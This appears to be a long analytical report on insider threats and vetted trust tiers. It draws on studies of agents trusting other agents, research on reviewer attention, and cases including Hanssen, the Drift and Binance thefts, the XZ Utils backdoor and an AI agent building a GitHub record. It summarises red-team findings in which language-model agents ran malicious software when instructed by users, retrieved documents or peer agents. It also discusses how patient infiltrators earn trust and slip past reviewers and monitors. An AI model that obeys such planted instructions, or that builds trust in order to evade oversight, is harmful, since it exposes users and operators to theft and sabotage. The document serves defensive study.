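Outside the laboratory, many people approve agents' actions without looking at them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of which were also among the 80, the approval prompts did not make clear what the action would do to the user's files. The reports are not a sample of ordinary use, so these figures do not measure how often people approve actions blindly.

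*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have both named as a core vulnerability approval fatigue, in which users who see many confirmation requests begin to accept them without scrutiny. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because reviewers tire, sending them every action can be less safe than sending fewer. But choosing which actions to send is difficult, since reviewers in that study agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky.

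### What AI agents accept from one another

If agents take over some of this checking, it matters whether they are more careful than people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 language models, acting as agents, would carry out an instruction to run malicious software. Seventeen models did so when the instruction came from a user, 15 when it came from a document the agent retrieved, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Three models that had resisted the instruction from a user or a document carried it out when another agent sent it.

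This supports the idea that agents trust their peers too much, but less strongly than the 100 percent figure suggests. Only one model had refused the user, so the difference between the user and peer results comes from that model alone. Each model faced up to 18 attempts per route, and the researchers counted it as vulnerable if any one succeeded, so the rates don't measure how often models failed. The other agent's request was also worded differently, so the sender was not the only thing that changed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

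The available tools also affected the outcome. In a follow-up with three of the models, none carried out the harmful part of another agent's request when their only tool was a narrow network utility, but all three did when they had a more flexible tool.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, isolated the effect of a peer's message. One agent passed its answer to another, which also had its own evidence, such as relevant text passages. The researchers compared the second agent's answers with and without the message, using five receiving models and five sets of questions. Of the 2,667 questions that the second agent answered correctly without the message, it got 297 (11 percent) wrong after seeing it. The rate was 32 percent for the worst combination of model and question set. In 77 of the 82 changed answers that the researchers examined, the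 second agent had adopted the wrong answer given in the message.

They then changed the label on the message. The receiving agents were about as likely to abandon a correct answer whether the label named a "teammate", an "unverified tool output" or no source. For two models, the results on one question set ruled out an effect of more than five percentage points, but other comparisons had too few cases to be certain. Telling agents to put their own evidence first did not help.

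A trusted label did not make these agents more gullible, so this result does not support the claim that scrutiny falls inside a vetted tier. A warning label did not make them more careful either, so an operator cannot rely on labels to make agents suspicious of strangers. The messages contained mistakes rather than harmful requests, and labels might matter more when an agent has a reason to refuse.

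People may respond to labels more than models do. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found this difference when it compared how people and models judged flawed arguments. Models' statements about trust also don't reliably predict their choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), all but two of the models tested reversed their preference between humans and algorithms when they had to choose one instead of rating their trust.

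Past conduct could give agents a better basis for trust than a label. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could identify the most reliable of four peers from earlier interactions. Even on very hard questions, the strongest models succeeded more than 85 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This ability helps against a peer that is often wrong, but it could also help a patient infiltrator, whose record is excellent until it acts.

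### Planted test items and other remedies

Deciding to pay more attention is unlikely to help much. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the low-prevalence effect. His team tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. This also increased false alarms.

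In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread such test items through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Ten percent of the 250 real displays contained a T. The researchers added 50 planted displays, which either all contained a T or came in bursts where half did. Both methods improved detection in the real displays about equally well, without a significant increase in false alarms.

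The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When participants searched for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking suggested that the planted items drew people's attention to similar shapes rather than making them search more thoroughly. This seriously limits the method's use in a vetted tier, because an operator can plant only the kinds of harm it has thought of, and an infiltrator may choose another.

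Planted items also take up reviewers' time. If one in 1,000 agent actions is hostile, an operator would have to add about 110 harmless imitations per 1,000 actions to make a tenth of everything under review look hostile, which gives reviewers 11 percent more work. Airports similarly use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, but mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Even if planted items do not improve attention, operators can use them to measure how often reviewers miss a known threat.

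The evidence for planted items is less encouraging in medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Organisations that can afford a second reviewer may therefore do better to spend the money on one than on planted items.

Feedback can help or harm, depending on when people receive it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that gave feedback after every trial, probably because most of it confirmed there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted items work by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback itself. An operator who keeps telling reviewers that the agents they checked were honest could therefore make those reviewers less likely to report the next infiltrator.

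A single visible failure has at most a brief effect on how closely people check. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second sample is very small, and participants were no more successful overall after seeing a visible failure than before.

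In tests on AI agents, Gong and colleagues removed a peer's message altogether. Removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the question set, while removing a right one lowered it by 21 to 25 points. For a filter to avoid lowering accuracy overall, about 66 percent of the messages it removed would have to be wrong on one set of questions, and 94 percent on another.

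## Two infiltrations by people: Robert Hanssen at the FBI and the Drift theft

Experiments can measure how attention falls over an hour or a working day, but an infiltrator may spend months or years among people who trust it. Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow on and off for 21 years while working for the FBI, the US agency responsible for catching foreign spies. The thieves who robbed Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, posed as a trading firm for about six months and then took about $285 million in minutes.

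### Hanssen's career and access

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 after four years in the Chicago police. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the background investigation and interviews gave no sign that he was likely to become a spy. In November 1979 he offered his services to Soviet military intelligence. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. His dwell time was 25 years from entry, or 21 years from his first harmful act.

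He spied for only about nine of those 21 years, from 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001. The first gap began when his wife caught him reading a message from the Soviets. The second began as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for a mole, a search Hanssen knew about. He does not seem to have planned the gaps to earn trust.

Hanssen's access grew with his career. In the early 1980s he worked in a budget unit that collected secrets from the whole intelligence division, and then in a unit that knew the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources. From 1995 he was the FBI's liaison at the State Department, where nobody supervised him or evaluated his work for six years. Through a computer there, he could reach the FBI's case system, which held thousands of classified documents that he had no need to see.

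The attorney general also appointed an outside commission, the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, led by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster. Its report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), estimates that Hanssen handed over 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks for about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. He betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviets executed at least three. He was not solely responsible for all of these losses, because Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer also spying for Moscow, had named some of the same people four months earlier.

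Hanssen's case supports the claim that valuable material is concentrated in a vetted tier, since few outsiders could have obtained any of this material. It gives less support to the claim that infiltrators gain by waiting. He passed on some of his most damaging secrets within two months of resuming contact in 1985. He had more to sell by then because the FBI had promoted him, and there is no evidence that he had held back until he could take more.

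There is also no evidence that Hanssen joined the FBI to spy. He told the commission that he had needed money to support a growing family. The Office of the Inspector General thought that traits he brought with him, including low self-esteem and a lifelong fascination with espionage, probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there. He is best described as a member who turned against a tier after admission, although a more thorough admission check might have detected some of those traits.

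### One re-check in 25 years

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him for a detailed statement of his finances, and it re-investigated his background only once, in 1996.

That re-check fell in the middle of his longest break from spying, but it still produced leads. A supervisor told the investigator that Hanssen was in the "doghouse" with a senior official over an issue involving a foreign intelligence service. Someone else mentioned his friendship with a Soviet defector. One person said his wife's wealthy family helped the couple, while another said he had money troubles. The commission found that nobody followed up on these comments or tried to establish the true state of his finances.

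The re-check system made this kind of failure likely. Investigators did not see the employee's personnel file or credit reports, and they mainly interviewed people the employee had suggested. Other staff then decided whether the employee should keep a clearance, and some of them only checked that the file mentioned each required topic.

Colleagues and relatives noticed other warning signs:

- In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. A supervisor dismissed the report, and the FBI had no procedure that required him to pass it on.
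- In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian officer in a garage and identified himself as an FBI agent. Russia protested to the US government, but the resulting FBI investigation did not identify him.
- While he was at the State Department, FBI specialists found password-breaking software on his computer. He said that he had needed it to connect a printer, and he suffered no consequences.

The FBI recorded none of Hanssen's many security violations in his personnel or security file. The violations showed that he was unfit to handle sensitive information, although, as the Office of the Inspector General acknowledges, they did not prove that he was a spy. Each incident could have had an innocent explanation, and without a central record, nobody had to explain them all together.

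The FBI's case system logged Hanssen's repeated searches for his own name and address, which he would have found hard to explain. But the FBI reviewed these logs only after someone made an allegation, and no allegation had prompted a review of his searches.

Much of this was general neglect of security, so not all of it is evidence that vetting lowers scrutiny. The FBI's polygraph policy is better evidence. In 1994 the bureau began to test all applicants but did not require tests for agents already on duty. Hanssen, who had access to some of the most sensitive secrets, therefore did not have to take a test that applicants with no access did.

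### The wrong suspect

In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and CIA lost nearly every important source they had in the Soviet Union. An FBI task force reported in 1987 that it had no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau. But the FBI's records were so poor that the task force could not work out which employees had known about the lost sources, and it investigated none of them. A joint team from the two agencies listed 40 CIA employees with access to the compromised operations in its 1993 report, but made no similar list for the FBI.

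After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI searched for a second, reportedly more damaging mole and settled on another CIA officer as its suspect. The Office of the Inspector General considered this initial choice understandable. A long investigation found no conclusive evidence against the officer, yet the investigators became convinced of his guilt. They read his ambiguous behaviour as suspicious and believed an objective process had singled him out. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a major spy, although several senior managers had serious doubts.

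The FBI later exonerated the officer. During the search, it had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. Meanwhile, Hanssen had found the investigation in the case system and learned the officer's name.

None of the FBI's routine checks had led to Hanssen. The search ended because the FBI obtained material from outside in late 2000 that identified him, which it has since described as original Russian documentation of an American spy. The FBI offered him a job at headquarters, where it could watch him more closely, and arrested him after he left a package for the Russians.

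### What polygraphs caught and missed

Ames spied from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994, and passed two CIA polygraphs during that time. In 1986 he showed possible signs of deception when asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, but the examiner accepted his explanation. In 1991 he reacted similarly to a question about hidden foreign contacts, then passed with a different examiner four days later. Neither 1991 examiner had the results of a new background investigation, in which colleagues described spending well beyond his salary. His pass made investigators less suspicious, and they suspended their inquiry that autumn. Financial records eventually exposed him. The commission reports that CIA investigators traced $1.3 million from unexplained sources, which became the basis for the FBI's case.

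The CIA then relied more heavily on polygraphs, which left several hundred employees with unresolved results. Some of their cases stayed open for years, delaying assignments and promotions. The CIA eventually closed all but a few as unrelated to spying. False alarms are likely to outnumber detected spies wherever spies are rare. As a made-up example, if five of 10,000 employees were spies, a test that flagged 80 percent of spies and 3 percent of honest people would flag four spies and about 300 honest employees. FBI managers had cited false positives when they rejected random polygraphs for their own staff after Ames's arrest.

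Polygraphs may also deter people, whatever their accuracy. Hanssen told investigators he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very high. Ames said he might not have started if he had known a polygraph was due the following year. Both men had reason to shift blame onto their agencies, so their statements are weak evidence. Hanssen thought a requirement to disclose his finances would have deterred him most.

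### From periodic to continuous vetting

The Webster commission accepted that the FBI could not eliminate spying. It aimed instead to reduce exposure and shorten dwell time, the period between "defection and detection".

By mid-2003 the FBI had added polygraphs to its five-year re-checks, begun random polygraphs, and created a separate security division, and it was about to introduce financial disclosure. Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003) adds that the bureau created a force of full-time security officers. Computer security improved more slowly. More than two years after Hanssen's arrest, the Office of the Inspector General still considered the case system insecure. Case agents had to review who had opened their files, and they received no immediate warning of improper access.

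The Office of the Inspector General also recommended that the FBI consider checking employees with unusually broad access more often and more thoroughly. A vetted tier usually does the opposite, giving its members broader access and checking them less.

A re-check every five years still leaves long gaps. In 2018 the US government began replacing periodic re-investigations with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search clearance holders' criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to changes. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021.

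Continuous vetting can reveal an arrest or a serious debt years before the next scheduled review. It would probably have drawn attention to Hanssen's debts in the late 1990s, but not to the cash he kept in his bedroom closet in the 1980s. It also misses warning signs that colleagues notice but don't report. Jack Teixeira, an airman with a top-secret clearance, shared classified documents in online chat groups from 2022 until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had noticed suspicious behaviour and failed to report it fully.

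Officials can count the alerts that continuous vetting produces and measure how much sooner they arrive. They have a much harder time establishing whether the system catches or deters more spies, because there are few known spies to compare.

### The Drift theft

Drift's attackers were hostile from their first meeting with its staff. Drift is an exchange where users bet on cryptocurrency prices, and it runs on the Solana blockchain, a shared public ledger. BitPinas' *Drift Protocol Hack Explained* summarises the company's account. From autumn 2025, people who said they represented a trading firm sought out Drift contributors at major cryptocurrency conferences. They knew the technology well and had professional backgrounds that Drift could verify. Between December and January they set up a vault, a pool of funds on the exchange, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They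 also held several working sessions with the team.

On 1 April 2026 the attackers took about $285 million. According to Value the Markets' *Drift Protocol Breach*, the theft lasted about 12 minutes, and the total value held on Drift fell from more than $550 million to about $247 million. In ForkLog's *Drift Protocol Reveals Details of $280 Million Hack*, Drift describes a "structured infiltration operation" that required an organisation's support and months of preparation. Drift based this account on a preliminary investigation, and a victim has some reason to emphasise its attackers' skill. But its claims about the meetings and the deposit are specific, and other people could check them.

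The deposit made the supposed firm look like a serious customer and gave its members a reason to keep talking to Drift's staff. An admission check that treats money at stake as evidence of good faith will be weak against an attacker who hopes to gain hundreds of times that amount.

Exchanges such as Drift often require several people to sign important changes, so that one dishonest or careless person cannot make them alone. This did not protect Drift, because the attackers already had the approvals they needed. Value the Markets reports that they used two transactions signed before the day of the theft to gain administrative control, which let them bypass the withdrawal limits.

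Requiring several signatures helps most when each signer separately understands and checks the request. Suppose each of two signers would spot a deceptive request 80 percent of the time. If they judge independently, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If both rely on the same misleading description, they may both miss it 20 percent of the time, in which case the second signature adds no protection. Signing in advance is also risky because circumstances can change between the approval and its use.

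The evidence for North Korean involvement is fairly strong but not conclusive. SolanaFloor's *Six-Month DPRK Plot Behind Drift's $285M Exploit Shocks Crypto Community* reports "medium-high confidence" in the link to a North Korean state group. Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a note by a US law firm, identifies the group as UNC4736, security companies' label for a set of related attacks. Mandiant, the security company Drift hired to investigate, had previously blamed the same group for the October 2024 theft from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business.

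### Remote workers who use AI

North Korea also places people in remote technology jobs at companies under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn wages for the government, though some have stolen data or cryptocurrency. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that workers in the schemes it had uncovered had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies.

AI helps these workers get and keep jobs. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that the workers had used AI to improve their application photographs and alter identity documents. In August 2025 Anthropic described workers who had used its Claude models to pass technical interviews and then do their daily work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without this help.

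An employer that tests applicants remotely may therefore learn what a person can do with AI but very little about who that person is. If the work is then good, managers have no reason to check again. Most of these workers seem to want the salary, so they shouldn't all be counted as infiltrators. But each has access that the North Korean government could later decide to use.

### The Binance theft

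In October 2026 attackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after months of preparation. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The attackers posed as an employer, much as the Drift attackers posed as a trading firm, but they did so to take over the computers of honest employees. This gave them access without Binance admitting them.

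*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer installed what seemed to be a popular AI coding tool, but it contained malicious software. Binance detected it and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer and the rest of the team. In September, a second engineer, who thought they were interviewing for a new job, downloaded a harmful file as part of an assignment, and Binance's security software did not detect it.

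The attackers then targeted the people with the most access. Only a limited number of engineers had direct access to Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of the company's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. The theft began nine days later.

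An internal alert about large transfers started Binance's investigation, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance had no procedure for cancelling the permissions the attackers were using and had to devise one during the theft. It eventually froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total.

### What waiting cost and what ended each case

| Case | Hostile on entry? | From entry to harm | Cost of waiting | How it came to light |
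|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | Probably not | Almost 4 years to first spying | None, since the FBI paid him | Information from outside the FBI |
| Drift | Yes | About 6 months | Months of work, with over $1 million at risk | The theft itself |
| Binance | No, outsiders took over honest employees | 4 to 8 weeks from the September breach | Little beyond the risk of discovery | An alert during the theft |

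Only the Drift attackers are known to have spent a substantial sum to earn trust, and even that was small compared with their gain. Suppose the operation cost $5 million, including the loss of the whole deposit, and a quick attack from outside would have gained nothing. Waiting would then be worthwhile if its chance of success were above about 2 percent. The $5 million figure is invented, but doubling it would raise the threshold only to about 4 percent.

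Waiting inside the tier can earn an employee money. Hanssen drew a salary throughout his career, and North Korean remote workers earn wages for as long as they go undetected. This makes *C*, the cost of waiting, negative in the inequality that compares waiting with an immediate attack, although concealment may still be stressful and arrest may be a serious risk.

The kind of harm affected how soon anyone noticed it. Nobody noticed Hanssen stealing information, even when he took original documents. The FBI knew it was losing sources but could not easily tell who had betrayed them. The thefts from Drift and Binance quickly became obvious because the money was gone. Better monitoring after the first harmful act could have exposed Hanssen years earlier, but it could have exposed the Drift theft only minutes earlier. A withdrawal limit that administrators could not quickly remove would have helped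 more at Drift.

### The infiltrators nobody finds

The evidence from these cases comes only from infiltrators who were discovered. The commission cites a count of 117 Americans who were prosecuted for espionage between 1945 and 1990 or against whom there was clear evidence, and notes that such figures omit undetected or unreported spying. The authorities learned of Hanssen's first period of espionage only when he described it after his arrest. If he had stopped for good in 1981, his spying might never have been discovered.

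The FBI also has evidence of infiltrators who may be missing from this record. In the late 1980s, an FBI team reviewed old allegations of spies in the bureau and concluded in an interim report that there had been two before 1964. The FBI abandoned the project in 1989, before the team reached the years when Hanssen was active.

The known spies may also be unusually careless. Hanssen deposited Soviet cash in an account under his own name, one block from FBI headquarters. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that he escaped detection because of the FBI's failings, not because he was a "master spy". A more careful spy might have lasted longer or never been discovered, so his 21 years are a poor guide to how long infiltrators usually go undetected.

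The record of thefts probably has the opposite bias from the list of convicted spies, which leaves out spies who were never caught. A loss of $285 million is hard to hide, so the largest thefts become public, while attackers who spend months at conferences and then give up leave little trace. A list of famous thefts therefore makes patience look more reliable than it is.

In a rare count of failed attacks, Binance says it stopped 57 other attempts by suspected North Korean attackers in 2026. One of the 58 attempts succeeded, a rate of less than 2 percent, but the attackers still took an average of about $60 million per attempt, excluding frozen assets. This average is not a fair estimate of what attackers can expect, because it comes from the victim of a record theft and leaves out exchanges that lost nothing. The 57 also include only attempts that Binance noticed, and it has not said how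 many involved months of preparation.

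## XZ Utils: a contributor who earned control of trusted software

A person or group using the name "Jia Tan" infiltrated XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools, by earning trust through useful work, whereas the people who robbed Drift deposited more than $1 million to look like a serious customer. Tan improved the tools for more than two years and became one of the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes enter the program and publish its releases. In February 2024, Tan published a release with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. This backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key control a server without logging in.

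### Why a compression library mattered to remote login

XZ Utils makes files smaller. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby, but much other software relied on it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu used it. Debian and Ubuntu are Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems built from thousands of separate programs.

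Administrators log in to remote servers with OpenSSH, which does not itself need XZ Utils. But Przymus and Durieux (2025) explain in *Wolves in the Repository* that some Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. The systemd code they added relied on the XZ library, so OpenSSH loaded that library too. Distributions that had not made this change, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, did not have the weakness. OpenSSH's developers had never chosen to trust XZ Utils, and many administrators probably didn't know that their login software depended on it.

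Users trust a distribution to supply the software they install, and the distribution trusts the maintainer who signs the releases it packages. Signatures gave no protection here because Tan created and signed both backdoored releases, as Collin confirms in his statement *xz backdoor*.

### From first contribution to backdoored release

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed most of these events from public emails and the project's history.

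| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2021 | Someone creates Tan's GitHub account |
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends XZ Utils a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
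| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes the first backdoored release |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes a second backdoored release |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund privately warns the distributions, and goes public the next day |

The complaints in 2022 came mainly from two accounts, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens". Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and one of the accounts then used his answer to argue for handing over the project. Collin had already written in May, before most of the complaints, that Tan might take a bigger role. Russ Cox concludes that the pressure worked, and it may have hastened the handover, but Collin also had good reason to welcome Tan's help, because he was an overstretched volunteer and Tan was doing real work.

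The admission check was therefore Collin's judgement of Tan's record. Admission reduced scrutiny, because Tan could then publish releases without anyone else's approval. Tan's standing also helped to deflect suspicion. In early March 2024, people testing the new release reported errors caused by the backdoor. Tan presented a false fix and quietly changed the backdoor to stop the errors.

Tan's dwell time was 29 months measured from the first contribution, 15 months from the first direct changes, and 33 days from the first backdoored release.

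### What is known about "Jia Tan"

The public record shows that the account contributed for more than two years, published the backdoored releases and urged distributions to adopt them. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) considered whether someone might have taken over an innocent contributor's computer. He thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

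Accounts of who used the name are inferences. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes the name as "presumably a pseudonym" and reports no known malicious content in the first contributions. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, offers three explanations. A small team may have run the whole operation, one person may have operated several identities, or Tan may have earned the position honestly and been manipulated by others in early 2024.

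If the third explanation is right, Tan was an honest member who turned against the tier, and the case is not evidence of deliberate waiting. Tan added the malicious changes at unusual hours, which fits this explanation but would also fit a rushed infiltrator or a second member of a team. The supporting accounts are harder to reconcile with an honest start. Many of the email addresses used to press Collin in 2022 have no other known history. Another account, "Hans Jansen", contributed a change in June 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and in March 2024 urged Debian to adopt the backdoored release. Tan was probably hostile from the start, though nobody has proved it.

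Evidence about Tan's location or employer is weaker still. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, looked for clues in the project's history, including the time zones recorded with each change. Two days later, Colomar reported a mistake, as some of the recent time stamps seemed to be Collin's, carried over when Tan reworked Collin's changes.

### How luck and openness exposed the backdoor

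Freund worked on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft and wrote that he was not a security researcher. He noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processing power. In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. At first he thought someone had compromised Debian's package, but he traced the problem to XZ Utils itself.

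It was lucky that the backdoor was slow and that someone so persistent noticed, but the way distributions release software did more to limit the damage. Debian and Fedora had put the new versions into their development or test editions, where they normally try out software before most users get it. This limited how many users were exposed during the 33 days before anyone understood the problem.

The attack might have failed even without Freund. On 29 February a developer who was cutting unnecessary dependencies proposed removing the XZ library from the part of systemd that OpenSSH used, and the systemd project accepted the change five days later. Russ Cox cites speculation by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that Tan knew the change was coming and hurried, which might explain the faults in the backdoor. Waiting is therefore risky even for an infiltrator nobody discovers, because ordinary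 maintenance can remove the access they are counting on.

Openness helped most once Freund had a reason to look. He could examine the code without anyone's permission, and others could reconstruct two years of events within days from public records. But openness had not prevented the attack. Part of the hidden change was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. Anyone could have compared the two, yet the releases had been available for weeks before Freund reported the difference.

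As far as is known, Tan never got to use the backdoor on a large scale. The case is strong evidence that a patient infiltrator can gain control of important software, but weaker evidence that patience is worthwhile, because more than two years of work apparently produced no benefit. If one programmer had worked on it half-time at a hypothetical salary of $150,000 a year, it would have cost about $180,000. That would be cheap for a government seeking access to servers around the world, even with a modest chance of success.

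### SolarWinds: taking over a trusted supplier

The SolarWinds attackers used trust that the company had already earned from its customers. SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software monitors organisations' networks, which requires wide access to them. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company in 2019 and added a backdoor to Orion updates, which SolarWinds signed and began distributing in March 2020. Outsiders had taken over an honest member of the trust zone, and its product changed after customers had approved it, as has also happened with browser extensions.

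In February 2021 the White House official Anne Neuberger said about 18,000 organisations had downloaded the malicious update. She said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of the total. SolarWinds later estimated the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through the update.

Both estimates show that value was concentrated in the supplier, which gave the attackers a possible way into thousands of networks, and in the small fraction of those networks worth attacking more closely. The number of members in a vetted tier is therefore a poor guide to its exposure. A registry could approve agents from 18,000 customers, and a hundred of those customers could still account for most of its potential losses.

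The SolarWinds backdoor went undetected for about nine months after the first malicious updates, until the security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. Securelist compares the two operations because both interfered with the process that turns source code into a finished release. The SolarWinds attackers had covert access to the company's development systems, while the XZ Utils attacker was a known contributor who worked in public. The XZ Utils backdoor was found sooner, which is consistent with the idea that open projects expose infiltrators faster. But two cases cannot establish this, and the XZ Utils backdoor also had a fault that made logins visibly slow, which may explain the earlier discovery.

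### What changed after the attack

Arch Linux began building XZ Utils from the public source code on the day of Freund's private warning, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Code hidden only in the packaged release would no longer reach their builds. A malicious maintainer could still change the source code, but more people would have a chance to see the change.

A newer release check is the cooldown, a waiting period before software adopts a newly published version. According to an October 2026 Socket headline listed by Plushcap, version 1.100 of the programming language Rust would add cooldowns to Cargo, its tool for fetching outside code. A seven-day cooldown would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went unexplained for 33 days. A longer one might have, but only because people like Freund were already running the new version, and little would be discovered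 during a cooldown if everyone waited.

Collin also gained a second main maintainer, a long-standing contributor to XZ Utils and Gentoo, and in January 2025 he opened an account for donations. Lone maintainers are usually advised to find a second one, but Tan gained access to the project by becoming Collin's second maintainer. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several parties to review each certified module. This would help only if the reviewers were independent and at least one examined the finished release.

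Large companies now offer help finding faults. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that paired the security company's engineers with OpenAI's models. In its first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 changes across 19 projects. Trail of Bits acknowledges that such models also produce large numbers of reports, some of them wrong, for overstretched maintainers to sort through. More bug reports could leave an exhausted volunteer in much the same position as Collin in 2022.

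In April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, reported similar approaches to other projects and said the XZ operation was probably not an isolated incident. In one case, strangers had asked to become maintainers of a popular JavaScript project, which refused. In June OpenSSF warned about reputation farming, which means making an account look more experienced or trusted than it is. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) reports that accounts had been adding comments and approvals to work that projects had finished more than a year earlier, which made the accounts appear to have contributed to well-known software.

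OpenSSF had not traced any attack to this practice, and some of the activity may have been ordinary spam. The practice does show how unreliable a public profile can be as an admission check. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Solar Designer, 2024) reproduces a message from the same discussion about a profile that seemed to show an accepted change to Linux that someone else had written. Solar Designer objected to OpenSSF's advice to lock old discussions, because late additions are sometimes useful.

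### Kai Gritun: a record built in two weeks

Unlike farmed approvals, which involve no real work, the AI agent "Kai Gritun" offered projects working code. Its GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026, and in about two weeks it proposed 103 code changes across 95 projects. Maintainers accepted some of them, and none is known to be malicious. The security company Socket drew attention to the account. According to a CSO Online article reposted by longform.social, the changes passed human review, and Socket acknowledged that they had improved the projects.

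Socket suspected reputation farming, partly because the agent advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a system for running personal AI agents. Accepted contributions would be good advertising for that service, so marketing explains the activity at least as well as a planned attack does.

Tan's account wrote more than 500 changes for several projects from early 2022, according to Securelist, or about four or five a week. Kai Gritun proposed about 50 a week. The figures are not equivalent, because Tan's counts changes written and Kai Gritun's counts changes proposed, many of which maintainers may have refused. Still, an agent can clearly produce the changes needed for a good record much faster than a person can. Any admission check that counts accepted contributions has therefore become easier to pass, and reputation scores in agent registries may have become easier to earn.

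The Kai Gritun case shows much less about how hard it would be to gain control of a project. Kai Gritun made about one proposal per project, whereas Tan worked with one maintainer for 14 months before adding changes directly. Accepting a small, harmless improvement is also very different from letting someone publish releases. Nobody knows whether Kai Gritun could have kept up such a relationship, or how much the agent's owner guided its work.

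AI may matter more because it lets one infiltrator approach many projects at once. As with repeated applications to a registry, more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each approach had a 1 percent chance of leading to a maintainer's position, 95 independent approaches would have a 62 percent chance of at least one success. Maintainers can lower that figure by sharing warnings, because discovery in one project would then endanger the other 94 attempts. They can also require a long working relationship before granting access, which takes time no matter how fast an agent writes code.

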